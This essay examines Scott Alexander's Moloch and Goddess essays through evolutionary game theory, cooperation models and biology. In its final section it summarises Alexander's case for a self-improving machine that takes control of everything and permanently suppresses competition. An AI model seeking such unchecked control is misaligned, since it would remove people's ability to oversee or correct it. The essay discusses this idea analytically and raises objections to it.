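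Steve then proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and they soon start to imitate him. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. A fine would work if the expected penalty were more than $299 a month. If inspectors caught only one polluter in ten, the fine would have to be more than $2,990. The king could also take almost all of each farmer's $700, and the farmers would still be slightly better off than without him. The example supports enforcement but doesn't show how to control the enforcer.

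Alexander chose a lake because waste drifts across any boundary, so dividing it into private plots wouldn't help. Larger owners would help if each had enough farms. If two companies owned 500 farms each, every $300 filter would save its owner $500, so both companies would install filters without a king. If four companies owned 250 farms each, a filter would save its owner only $250, so none of them would install one.

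The farmers could also write a better pact, one that takes effect only if all thousand sign and that a court would then enforce. Mike could no longer earn $999 by refusing, because without his signature there would be no pact and he would soon earn nothing, like everyone else. But one careless or stubborn owner could block the agreement, and the last to sign could demand a payment from the rest. In the same FAQ, Alexander describes a similar problem in a town whose residents want to ban wasp farming, where a single holdout makes everyone else's agreement useless. He adds that an association that binds every resident, collects dues and punishes offenders is a government.

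Alexander's real-life example is the northern cod off Canada. Fishermen could see the stock might collapse, but each expected competitors to catch whatever he left. Alexander thinks strict government quotas could have saved the fishery.

### When trust is enough

In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

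| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *q*, A gets an average of 4*q* from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare, so A should hunt stag if *q* is more than one half. Nobody has to punish a hunter who deserts a partner, because the deserter gets 2 instead of 4.

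Trust is harder to maintain in a large group. Suppose the hunt needs everyone, the payoffs stay the same, and each hunter is 95 per cent likely to turn up. With ten hunters, the chance that the other nine all come is 63 per cent, so it is worth going. With twenty, the chance falls to 38 per cent, and a sensible hunter goes after a hare instead. The citizens who give themselves electric shocks have the same problem across a whole country, and anyone who refuses alone is killed.

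The LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that many apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts, because the players may meet again, have reputations to protect, be able to sign enforceable contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think.

Repetition, for example, turns the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into a stag hunt if another round is likely enough. If there is a three in four chance of another round after each one, two players who cooperate until the other defects earn an average total of 12 each. Against such a player, a constant defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns 3. Two constant defectors earn 4 each. The cooperative strategy therefore earns more on average than constant defection if the chance that the partner also uses it is more than one in five.

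This works less well for a thousand fish farms. A farmer will hardly notice the $1 that one polluter costs him, and if he retaliates by switching off his own filter, he hurts 998 farmers who did nothing wrong. Even where cooperation is stable, there may be several stable arrangements, and people still need to settle on the same one. This is the "Schelling problem" of the post's title, named after the economist Thomas Schelling.

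Trust can even discourage cooperation, as in another example from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. A million customers each pay Wanda $100 a year for widgets, and her competitor Wayland charges $150. Wanda does something horrible that brings her an extra $10 million a year. A boycott would make her stop only if more than 100,000 customers took part. A customer who expects few others to join would waste $50 by switching to Wayland, and so would one who expects far more than 100,000 to join, because the boycott would succeed without her. Alexander's solution is a law against the act, since people can vote for it without guessing how many others will boycott.

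### Selection as a prisoner's dilemma

Jonah Wilberg, in a sequence of LessWrong posts from 2025 and 2026, argues that the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma is the game closest to what Alexander means by Moloch. The first post, *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, starts from a mismatch in the essay. Alexander says that competitors who refuse a sacrifice die out, and that the process continues until nothing is left to sacrifice. But in the standard prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who keeps silent only gets a worse sentence. Nobody replaces him, and the game ends after one move.

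In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and Flood described it in a 1952 RAND report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Wilberg's model keeps the payoffs but removes the choice. Members of a very large population are cooperators or defectors by nature, meet in random pairs for one round, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.

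Let *x* be the share of cooperators. Since pairs are random, anyone's partner is a cooperator with probability *x*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average earnings of the two types are:

- cooperators: C = 3*x* + 0(1 − *x*) = 3*x*
- defectors: D = 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*

The average for the whole population is A = *x*C + (1 − *x*)D. Under the replicator equation, the cooperators' share grows when they earn more than this average and shrinks when they earn less:

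d*x*/d*t* = *x*(C − A)

Here d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which the share changes. Putting in the formula for A gives C − A = (1 − *x*)(C − D), so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(C − D)

With these payoffs, C − D = 3*x* − (1 + 4*x*) = −1 − *x*. This is negative for every possible *x*, so cooperators decline in any population that starts with both cooperators and defectors.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Population average | d*x*/d*t* |
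|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 | −0.10 |

Cooperators decline slowly when defectors are rare, fastest when both types are common, and slowly again towards the end. A population of only cooperators doesn't change, but a single defector is enough to start the decline. Defectors spread because they are always more successful than cooperators, but as they spread, the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. It equals 1 + 3*x* − *x*², where *x* is the share of cooperators.

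The speed of the decline depends on how strongly payoffs affect growth. If an advantage of one point means 100 per cent faster growth per unit of time, cooperators fall from 99 per cent to half in 2.5 units and to 1 per cent in about 6.6. If it means 1 per cent faster growth, the same decline takes a hundred times as long.

Other payoffs can lead to a stable mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives R. A. Fisher's explanation of why the sexes are about equally common. When females outnumber males, the average male has more grandchildren than the average female, and when males outnumber females, the reverse is true. Being rare is an advantage, so neither sex disappears. A rare cooperator in Wilberg's model has no such advantage, because the last one earns 0 from every meeting while the defectors around it earn about 1.

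### How well the model fits

Wilberg's best examples are the rats, the sweatshops and cancer. Artistic rats, fair employers and healthy cells are the cooperators, and their more ruthless rivals replace them. This doesn't require the rats to reason about each other, which cells couldn't do anyway. He acknowledges that the model doesn't fit all fourteen examples and doubts that any single model would.

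It may fit one more example than he claims. In the original story, the fish farmers disconnect their filters after seeing how much more Steve earns. If people copy higher earners, the more profitable choices can spread through a population the way genes do, even if nobody dies or goes bankrupt. The lake would then follow the same equation, with a constant difference of −300 in place of −1 − *x*, because a farm with a filter always earns $300 less than one without.

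The model covers only one sacrifice, though, while Alexander describes an endless series. Once every rat is a defector, the population stops changing. Modeling the next sacrifice means introducing a nastier type, such as cannibals, and treating the existing rats as the cooperators. Subtracting 2 from every payoff gives a second game with payoffs of 3, 1, −1 and −2, in which the average falls from 1 to −1. The equation can describe each step, but it doesn't show that another will follow. Alexander's explanation is that technology keeps creating new opportunities.

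The payoffs also stay fixed while the population changes. On a real island, competition for food would intensify as the rats multiplied and ease after most of them had died. The replicator equation tracks only each type's share of the population, so it can't show whether the population is starving. If every payoff were 10 points higher, cooperators would disappear just as fast, but the average payoff would fall from 13 to 11. The model therefore supports Alexander's claim that a value can disappear, but not his claim that competition reduces everyone to subsistence. In the cancer example, a tumour that wins inside the body dies with it, but the equation has no term for the death of the whole population.

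A deeper problem is that the payoffs stand for two different things. In the evolutionary model they measure reproduction, so a fall from 3 to 1 means everyone reproduces less. But when Alexander's rats give up art, the island still feeds ten thousand of them, and the average rat still leaves about one surviving child. The rats have lost something they cared about that was never part of the payoff. Similarly, if all the sweatshop owners cut wages, their profits may end up where they started, while their workers are worse off.

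A simpler model than the prisoner's dilemma can explain why the rats lose their art. Suppose artists reproduce 10 per cent more slowly than other rats, whatever their neighbours do. Then the artists' share of the population, *x*, follows d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*(1 − *x*), and art disappears. For selection to eliminate a valued trait, the trait only has to reduce its owner's number of successors. The prisoner's dilemma also requires the trait to help others reproduce, which is plausible for rats that limit how many nuts they eat but much less so for rats that paint.

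### Can anything defeat Moloch in this model?

Wilberg then argues that two common remedies for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma fail in the evolutionary version. One is to make people care more about one another, and the other is to change the payoffs, as a mob boss does when he threatens to shoot anyone who confesses. He infers that if the model really described civilization, only something able to change the whole system at once could save it.

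Enough concern for others leads players to cooperate in the ordinary game. Suppose each player counts a partner's points at a fraction *a* of his own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting 5, so cooperating is better if *a* is more than 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if *a* is more than 1/4. Anyone who values a partner's points at more than two thirds of his own will therefore cooperate every time. In the evolutionary game, however, the number of offspring depends only on the points a player earns himself. Altruists still earn 3*x* against the defectors' 1 + 4*x*, so they still decline. If a religious revival suddenly created many more altruists, the decline would start again from a higher point.

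Wilberg is right about this, but only because he assumes that cooperation spreads through payoffs alone. People also teach, preach and admire. Suppose that in each unit of time a fraction *m* of the defectors becomes cooperators through persuasion, and let *s* measure how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*sx*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*) + *m*(1 − *x*)

Cooperators now settle at the share where *sx*(1 + *x*) = *m*. If *s* is 0.01, converting 0.75 per cent of the defectors in each unit of time keeps half the population cooperating. Fiercer competition requires more persuasion. Persuasion can also go the other way, as when children leave the Quiverfull movement. The result therefore depends on the two rates, and steady teaching can sustain cooperation where a single revival can't.

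The argument about payoffs is weaker. Wilberg says that a local treaty or better rules in one organization won't be enough, because the model describes every interaction in a whole population. But when pairs are random, everyone sometimes plays under the local rules. If police watch half of all meetings and fine defectors 5 points there, a defector loses 2.5 points on average, and the difference in average payoff between cooperators and defectors becomes 1.5 − *x*. This is always positive, so cooperators take over even though half of all meetings are unpoliced. With a fine of 3 points, the difference is 0.5 − *x*, and the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

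Local rules fail more easily if defectors can avoid them, as a factory owner does by moving to a country with weaker laws. This is a serious problem for real governments, but it doesn't arise in Wilberg's model, where nobody chooses whom to meet. The claim that one must change everything at once needs the extra assumption that defectors can avoid local rules.

He also says that critics who point to how much people already cooperate need to show that this isn't a temporary effect of abundant resources. He wonders whether fossil fuels explain much of modern cooperation. But any rise in cooperation could then count as a temporary exception to a long-term decline. Testing the idea would require saying in advance how scarce resources must become before cooperation falls, and then comparing places where they have become that scarce.

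In reply to a comment on the first post, Wilberg agrees that the bare model's collapse can be prevented if players remember earlier games or meet mainly their neighbours. Recognizing similar partners can also help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated agents that cooperate with those they infer to be like themselves, and cooperation emerged in the population.

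## How the Goddess story turns selection towards cooperation

In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, a population that only multiplies ends up consisting of defectors. In *The Goddess of Everything Else*, Alexander starts with creatures that only multiply and ends with cathedrals, democracies and poems, using the same device three times along the way before he abandons it.

### The plot

The crab-clawed Goddess of Cancer gives only one order, "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER." When she gives it over the mudflats, single-celled creatures come to life and start fighting one another. The Goddess of Everything Else wades through the mud and sings to them about oak trees, tigers and dolphins. They long for what she describes but can't follow her, because their maker gave them no goals beyond that order.

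The Goddess of Everything Else lets the cells keep obeying the Goddess of Cancer's command to multiply. She tells them that multiplying, if they pursue it with devotion, will lead them to serve her. The cells then join together, one as an eye and another as a neuron. The bodies they form fly to empty islands and soon far outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp, so the cells obey the command to multiply better by cooperating.

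She responds with her left hand by getting the members of a group to cheat one another, and with her right by setting whole groups against each other. The same thing happens in the next two rounds.

| Who joins together | What they gain | Cheating inside the group | Conflict between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells form plants and animals | They reach new islands and outnumber the cells left behind | Cells multiply into tumours | Animals kill one another and whole species die out |
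| Animals form packs and hives, and humans form villages | Many can combine their skills | Some steal from the common store, or hang back in the hunt and eat the meat | Ants fight ants, and tribes kill or enslave their neighbours |
| Tribes form civilizations | Trade, protection, larger empires | Riots, pogroms, coups and civil wars | Nuclear war |

The humans reasonably doubt the Goddess. They say that if a tribe beats its swords into ploughshares, its neighbours will kill it. She promises that chieftains who pursue her vision of art and plenty will have greater empires and richer treasuries.

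After the missiles, the survivors rebuild, and the Goddess of Everything Else tells children about rewritten genomes and a galaxy full of minds. They give her the usual answer. This time she laughs and tells them that, over all these years, she has chipped away at their old nature until nothing is left of it, and they are free to go and "do everything else". The people leave Earth and spread over the stars.

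### Bodies and hives

The early rounds resemble what biologists call the major transitions in evolution, a term from a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) defines such a transition by two conditions. Creatures that could once reproduce alone can do so only as part of a larger unit, and the unit has so little internal conflict that it behaves like a single organism.

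Animal and plant bodies meet both conditions, as do colonies of honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and higher termites. Cooperative vertebrates such as wolves meet neither, and West and colleagues put humans in the same category. The story's second round therefore groups the hive, a completed transition, with packs and villages whose members can still leave and breed elsewhere.

An animal's body holds together because its cells all descend from one fertilized egg and, apart from new mutations, carry the same genes. A skin cell leaves no offspring, but the animal's eggs or sperm pass on its genes. West and colleagues found that bodies whose cells can't live apart evolved only where daughter cells stayed attached after dividing. The cells of cellular slime moulds live separately and crawl together only in harsh conditions, and this has never led to a permanent body. Alexander's cells, which "joined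 hands in friendship", come together more as slime mould cells do than as the cells of an embryo do.

In a hive, the founders' fidelity helps selection favour cooperation. If a mother mates with only one male for life, her offspring are on average related by one half both to their full siblings and to their own young. A daughter who stays to help loses nothing genetically if she raises one extra sibling for each offspring she gives up, and she gains if she raises more. Colonies with a worker caste evolved only from families of this kind or from asexual ones.

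Even so, some conflict remains. Because of the way bees inherit their genes, a worker is related to her own sons by one half but to her brothers by only one quarter, so she would gain by laying male eggs. Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs so efficiently that they gain little by laying them. In *Melipona* bees, between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use.

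### Cancer and other cheats

Cancer is a real example of the cheating in the first round. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five ways the cells of a body cooperate. They limit their own division, die when they become useless or dangerous, specialize, share resources and look after the tissue around them. Cancer cells stop cooperating in all five ways. They keep dividing, survive when they should die, lose their specialized form, draw in extra blood vessels and destroy the surrounding tissue. Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, and each time they needed some way to restrain such cells.

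Alexander gets the order of events right. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the earliest bodies had no internal conflict because they were small and harmful mutations were extremely rare. The danger increased as bodies grew larger. If one cell division in a billion produced a cheat, a body of a thousand cells would almost never contain one, but a body of ten trillion would contain about ten thousand.

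Aktipis and colleagues report that whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest, and that more than 380 post-mortems of laboratory naked mole rats revealed no malignant tumours. Selection on whole animals has evidently produced strong defences. In the story, loyal cells resist because they remember the Goddess's words, whereas real cells have overlapping controls that stop them from dividing at the wrong time and can make them kill themselves.

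The story's contrast between the two goddesses is also less clear in real tumours. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes how cancer cells may start to cooperate again in advanced disease, benefiting the tumour at the body's expense. They release growth factors that help their neighbours, and some may even stop dividing to support others.

### Selection inside groups and between them

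The competition that the Goddess of Cancer drives has opposite effects within and between groups. Cheats do well inside a group, but a group full of cheats does badly against other groups. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* describes how altruism can evolve if competition between groups is strong enough to outweigh the advantage of selfishness within each one.

Suppose two groups of a thousand play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Players meet only members of their own group and leave offspring in proportion to their points.

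| | Cooperators before | Average points of a cooperator | Average points of a defector | Cooperators among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 84% |
| Group B | 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Both together | 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 59% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because group A has more than twice as many offspring as group B. This happens only if the groups start with very different shares of cooperators. Even if they started with 80 and 20 per cent, the overall share would fall from 50 per cent to 47.

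Even the more successful version can't last if the groups stay as they are, because defectors gain on cooperators inside group A every generation. New groups must keep forming, and they must differ from one another as much as the old ones did. Animal bodies meet this condition because each starts from a single cell, so a mutant cell in one animal doesn't usually spread to the next animal's body.

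Human groups have no such bottleneck, and neighbouring groups are often alike. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that this similarity can greatly weaken selection for cooperation. If groups compete mostly with their neighbours, a cooperative group usually faces others that are just as cooperative and therefore just as hard to beat.

### Does conquest build civilizations?

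Competition between groups can make people cooperate. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone in their group. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which contributions rose sharply when groups competed, even though the players changed groups every round. Players also earned more on average. But war, unlike a laboratory contest for money, destroys much of what the winners hoped to gain.

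Darwin made a similar point about warfare in 1871, in a passage that *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* quotes. He wrote that a tribe with more brave, sympathetic and faithful members than another would "succeed better and conquer the other", which means that sympathy within a tribe helps it defeat outsiders.

The historian Peter Turchin has extended the argument to whole civilizations. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) summarizes his view that military technologies such as chariots and firearms drove the growth of ever larger cooperative societies. If Turchin is right, the civilizations of the third round owe a good deal to the Goddess of Cancer's right hand. The promise of greater empires then sounds less gentle, since an empire can grow by taking its neighbours' land as well as by trade. Alexander comes close to admitting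 this when victorious tribes enslave and absorb the losers, and the Goddess of Cancer begins to think that tribes might not be so bad after all.

Biologists disagree about whether civilization is a major transition. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, includes societies with language in his revised list. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that people, like the cells of a body, divide their labour, communicate and depend on one another. Nejad Kourki replies that societies don't reproduce as units. A hive sends out a swarm that founds another hive, but states mostly survive, grow or collapse without leaving offspring. His objection is convincing if a transition has to create a new kind of organism, which is also how West and colleagues use the term.

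Humans have not completed the transition, which may be fortunate for anyone who shares Alexander's values. A heart cell cooperates almost perfectly but has no life of its own. Competition between groups rewards cooperation that helps the group win, and has no particular tendency to produce music or philosophy. The Goddess promises cooperation together with music and philosophy, but the biology supports only her promise of cooperation.

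### When cooperation wins

Wilberg's model of the Goddess is a game called Harmony, in which R > T > S > P. The reward for mutual cooperation exceeds the temptation to defect, and the sucker's payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose that R = 5, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. If *x* is the share of cooperators, then cooperators earn 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x* on average and defectors earn 3*x*. The difference is 1 + *x*, the reverse of the −1 − *x* that made cooperators die out in Wilberg's model of Moloch. Even a tiny minority of cooperators will take over, and the average payoff rises from 0 to 5.

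Like the gloomy model, this one assumes a very large population, random pairs and types that breed true. It describes what the Goddess promises, but not the struggle that follows. In a Harmony game, a lion that hung back from the hunt would do worse than the others, so the Goddess of Cancer would have nothing to offer with her left hand. The model also doesn't explain how a prisoner's dilemma could become a Harmony game.

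*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) examines several mechanisms that allow cooperation to evolve and shows that each one changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. One of these mechanisms is kinship. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* = 1 and raises its partner's by *b* = 3. Because relatives share genes, the paper adds the partner's payoff, weighted by their relatedness *r*, to the player's own. It then divides the sum by 1 + *r* so that the pair's total stays the same. For full siblings, *r* is one half.

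| Payoff | Between strangers | Between full siblings |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperate) | 2 | 2 |
| T (defecting against a cooperator) | 3 | 1.67 |
| S (cooperating with a defector) | −1 | 0.33 |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, both in the prisoner's dilemma between strangers and in the Harmony game between siblings, but between siblings cooperation leaves more. The Goddess likewise keeps selection in place and makes cooperation the way to leave more copies.

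#### Meeting one's own kind

The general condition here is *rb* > *c*, known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Kinship is only one way to satisfy it. Let *r* be the extra chance that a cooperator has, compared with a defector, of meeting another cooperator. A cooperator's partner is then a cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector's partner is one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The average earnings are:

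- cooperators: *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − *c*
- defectors: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*

The difference is *rb* − *c*, regardless of the share of cooperators. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators spread if *r* is above one third and decline if it is below.

Wilberg points out that reputations, common institutions and the freedom to leave a bad partner can all raise *r*. If cooperators can leave easily, defectors increasingly have to deal with one another. This works only if people can recognize defectors, who have an incentive to hide.

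The rule also assumes that *r* stays constant and that a cooperator gives up the same payoff whatever the partner does. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 violate the second assumption, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. By Taylor and Nowak's method, cooperators die out if relatedness is below 1/4, take over if it is above 2/3, and coexist with defectors in between. A population of full siblings would settle at two thirds cooperators, while clones would all cooperate.

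A major transition requires more than satisfying Hamilton's rule. West and colleagues stress that a large enough benefit can make it worthwhile to help a distant relative, but it won't remove the conflict of interest between the helper and the relative.

#### Meeting again

Repeated play works differently. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If each round leads to another with probability *w*, a population of such players can resist constant defectors when

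*w* > (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, the same as for players who never forgive a defection. Taylor and Nowak find that reputation has the same effect. If cooperators refuse to help known defectors, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation replaces *w* in the formula.

But constant defection is stable too, however long the game lasts. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round to every partner and never makes up the loss. So repetition can preserve cooperation, but it doesn't explain how cooperation began. The share of tit-for-tat players needed for cooperation to spread does shrink in longer games, from one in five when games average four rounds to about one in 197 when they average a hundred.

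These figures apply to a population with only these two strategies, in which nobody makes a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defected by accident, they would take turns punishing each other until another accident broke the cycle.

#### Having few neighbours

Players on a network meet only the neighbours linked to them. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* > *k*, where *b* is the benefit to the neighbour helped, *c* is what the helper gives up, and *k* is the average number of neighbours. If players have four neighbours on average and give up 1 to help each of them, each neighbour must gain more than 4 for selection to favour cooperation.

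In the main model, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. A cooperator competing for it has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector, because cooperators form clusters. That extra neighbour gives the cooperator a benefit *b*, but the cooperator gives up *c* for each of its *k* neighbours. The cooperator has the advantage if *b* is greater than *ck*.

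"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator in a population of *N* has a better chance of taking over than 1/*N*, the chance for a type with no effect on reproduction. In a population of 500, cooperation could meet the condition and still disappear almost every time.

The outcome also depends on how individuals replace one another. If players sometimes copy a neighbour instead of dying, the ratio has to exceed *k* + 2. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* adds that the threshold falls when well-connected individuals change their behaviour less often than others, and rises when they change it more often.

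Ohtsuki and colleagues also assume that the network is fixed, that the population is much larger than *k*, and that the game has only a small effect on who survives. The last assumption excludes the conditions Alexander fears most, such as those on his island of starving rats, where small differences in food decide who lives.

### Two gods or one system?

Wilberg at first had separate models for Moloch and the Goddess, which couldn't explain why one should prevail over the other. In a post from February 2026, he combines them using repetition, networks and the choice of partners. He treats the two deities as attractors of one system, states it tends to move towards. In mythological terms, the Moloch essay has a single dark god and the Goddess story has a war between good and evil. Wilberg proposes that both deities are aspects of a larger godhead, and that people help decide which of them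 appears.

The description fits repeated games best. In a game with an average of four rounds, a population that starts with 25 per cent tit-for-tat players moves towards cooperation, while one that starts with 15 per cent moves towards defection. In the simple model with benefits and costs, however, the starting share doesn't affect the outcome, which changes only if *r* crosses *c*/*b*.

Wilberg advises doing just that, through lasting relationships, public records, independent audits and real alternatives for people who want to leave. He also recommends reforms that make those who adopt them more successful than their rivals, so that others copy them. This improves on the claim that only changing the entire system could defeat Moloch. But the people who profit from cheating can undermine these measures by faking their records or making it harder to leave. The models take *w* and *r* as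 given, so they can't predict which side would succeed.

Sorting people into better company also does little good when everyone gets the benefit, whether or not they cooperate. The fish farmers have this problem, because clean water reaches the polluters too. A reader raised this objection with Wilberg, using the example of not building an AI that kills everyone. Wilberg accepted the point, but thinks network effects weaken in such cases rather than disappear. Where they are too weak, people need rewards, punishments or agreements.

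### What happens in the last round?

Until the last round, the Goddess of Everything Else always explains why her followers will outnumber or outcompete the others. In the last round, she gives no such reason and just tells the children that they no longer have any drive to multiply, conquer and kill.

Part of this is plausible, since people already care about many things besides having descendants. But a change in what most people want doesn't end selection. If one settler in a million keeps the old drive and passes it on, and this group grows 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, it will make up half the population after about 1,400 years. The ending can last only if nobody can inherit the drive, or if something stops those who have it from outgrowing everyone else.

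One reader of *The Goddess of Everything Else* objected that spreading across countless stars sounds more like the Goddess of Cancer's programme than her rival's. The same reader suggested that humans now care about passing on their morality, so evolution spreads that instead. Good people would then again be the ones who multiply, but only if their morality didn't slow them down. If scruples about how to treat a new planet delayed one group, less scrupulous settlers would get there first.

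Another reader complained that other species drop out of the story. After ants fight ants and chimpanzees fight gibbons, the Goddess speaks only to humans, who unite and take over. The reader wanted a version in which people use their foresight to look after whole ecosystems, and rejected the reply that humanity may have had to unite first.

Biology has good examples for that version. The cells of animals and plants arose from a partnership between two very different microbes, and leaf-cutter ants can't live without the fungus they farm. Such partnerships are most secure when the partners reproduce together, so that neither can prosper by ruining the other. *Buchnera* bacteria, for example, pass from a mother aphid to her young. Humans don't depend on most wild species in this way, which may be why the Goddess has no way to help those species that would also make an empire richer.

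Alexander includes one possible safeguard for his ending. In the future the Goddess shows the children, "omnibenevolent angels" rule over billions of beings, every one different. If the angels are there to prevent the old competition from starting again, even his hopeful story relies on a supreme power.

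## The Gardener: whether one supreme power is the way out

The Goddess story mentions angels only in passing, but *Meditations on Moloch* concludes that a supreme power is needed. Alexander writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden, where a single gardener decides what grows where. He argues that competition will erode all human values unless people install a Gardener "over the entire universe" who cares about those values.

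### From agreements to a Gardener

Alexander starts with cases where enforcement works, such as the mob boss whose threats keep both prisoners silent. A government with a monopoly on force prevents arms races among its citizens, and he expects an effective world government would soon end them among countries.

But enforcers compete too. Alexander thinks long prison sentences are unfair to prisoners and to the society that pays for them. Yet if a politician helps shorten them and one released prisoner then kills a family, the politician's career is over. So even politicians who agree with him leave the sentences alone.

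The United States tries to control its enforcers with several levels of government, a constitution and checks and balances, while Saudi Arabia puts one man in charge. Alexander thinks critics have been unfair to the argument for monarchy. In his view, a king has already won every competition, so he doesn't need to sacrifice anything for an advantage. But everyone then depends on one man's whims, and Alexander gives the emperor Caligula as an example. Central authority risks producing a Stalin, but without it people stay trapped in competition. At this point, Alexander calls the choice a really hard problem and leaves it open.

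Alexander decides after considering two neoreactionary answers. Land's is to let competition run. In Alexander's account, Land objects to feeding people who could never survive on their own, and he identifies Gnon with the old maxims in a Kipling poem, such as "If you don't work you die." Alexander replies that people who do work also die. Obeying the maxims doesn't protect a society for long, because the same process that rewards it today will destroy it when something stronger comes along. He says Land missed only the last step, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, the winner of the competition could be highly intelligent and want nothing worth having. Carlsmith makes a related objection, that anyone who worships strength for its own sake must also worship a self-replicating grey goo if the goo wins.

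Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary writer, would shut out competition. In passages that Ricón also quotes in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Franklin proposes patriarchy and eugenics instead of unplanned evolution, a "rational theocracy" instead of a marketplace of ideas, and a strict hierarchy instead of politics. He thinks a society might manage this in its own small walled garden, even if the rest of the world doesn't.

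Alexander says he may agree with Franklin more than he has ever agreed with anyone, but he rejects the plan. People outside the wall would keep developing the weapons, machines and ideas that the garden had banned. The garden could then lose, compete, or spend more and more on its wall. Its founders also wouldn't get the society they wanted, because every advance outside would leave fewer ways of life strong enough to survive.

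Suppose the garden starts out as rich as its neighbours and has to spend the equivalent of 5 per cent of its neighbours' income on defence. If their economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the garden's by 1 per cent, defence takes 5 per cent of the garden's income at first, 36 per cent after a century and all of it after about 153 years. Alexander's objection depends on defence getting more expensive as the outsiders get stronger, since a cheap deterrent would change the result.

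If submission and walls both fail, the remaining option is to take control of everything, and Alexander thinks machines make this possible. Following Bostrom, he reasons that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, which could do the same, and the cycle might be so fast that the first machine to start it would be far ahead of everyone else. It could then permanently suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. If it shared human values, they could flourish under its protection. Alexander thinks humanity would be doomed if several machines reached that stage at once.

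Alexander calls the god on humanity's side Elua, a name from the Kushiel fantasy novels. Elua is the god of flowers, free love and "all soft and fragile things", to which Alexander adds art, science, philosophy and community. He writes that only another god can kill Moloch, and that Elua needs people's help to do it. Elua has somehow survived so far, he says, while the gods who oppose him keep having unfortunate accidents. Carlsmith points out that this is odd, because if goodness is just one goal among many, it's unclear why it should have any special advantage. If it does have one, the case for a Gardener is weaker, because kindness may be able to survive competition without one.

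### Does a ruler stand outside competition?

Several LessWrong commenters rejected the claim about monarchs, arguing that a king needs generals and officials to carry out his orders and is always competing with the people who could replace him. One cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, which argues that dictators and elected leaders both have to satisfy their supporters to keep power, and differ mainly in how many supporters they need.

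A dictator has incentives like any other ruler, and his are worse for most of his subjects. Suppose a ruler has $60 million to spend on staying in power. He can buy clean water for the whole country, which is worth $20 to each person, or he can give the money to his supporters. If he depends on a hundred generals, he can give each of them $600,000, and none of them would prefer the water. If he depends on ten million voters, he can give each of them only $6, so they would prefer the water.

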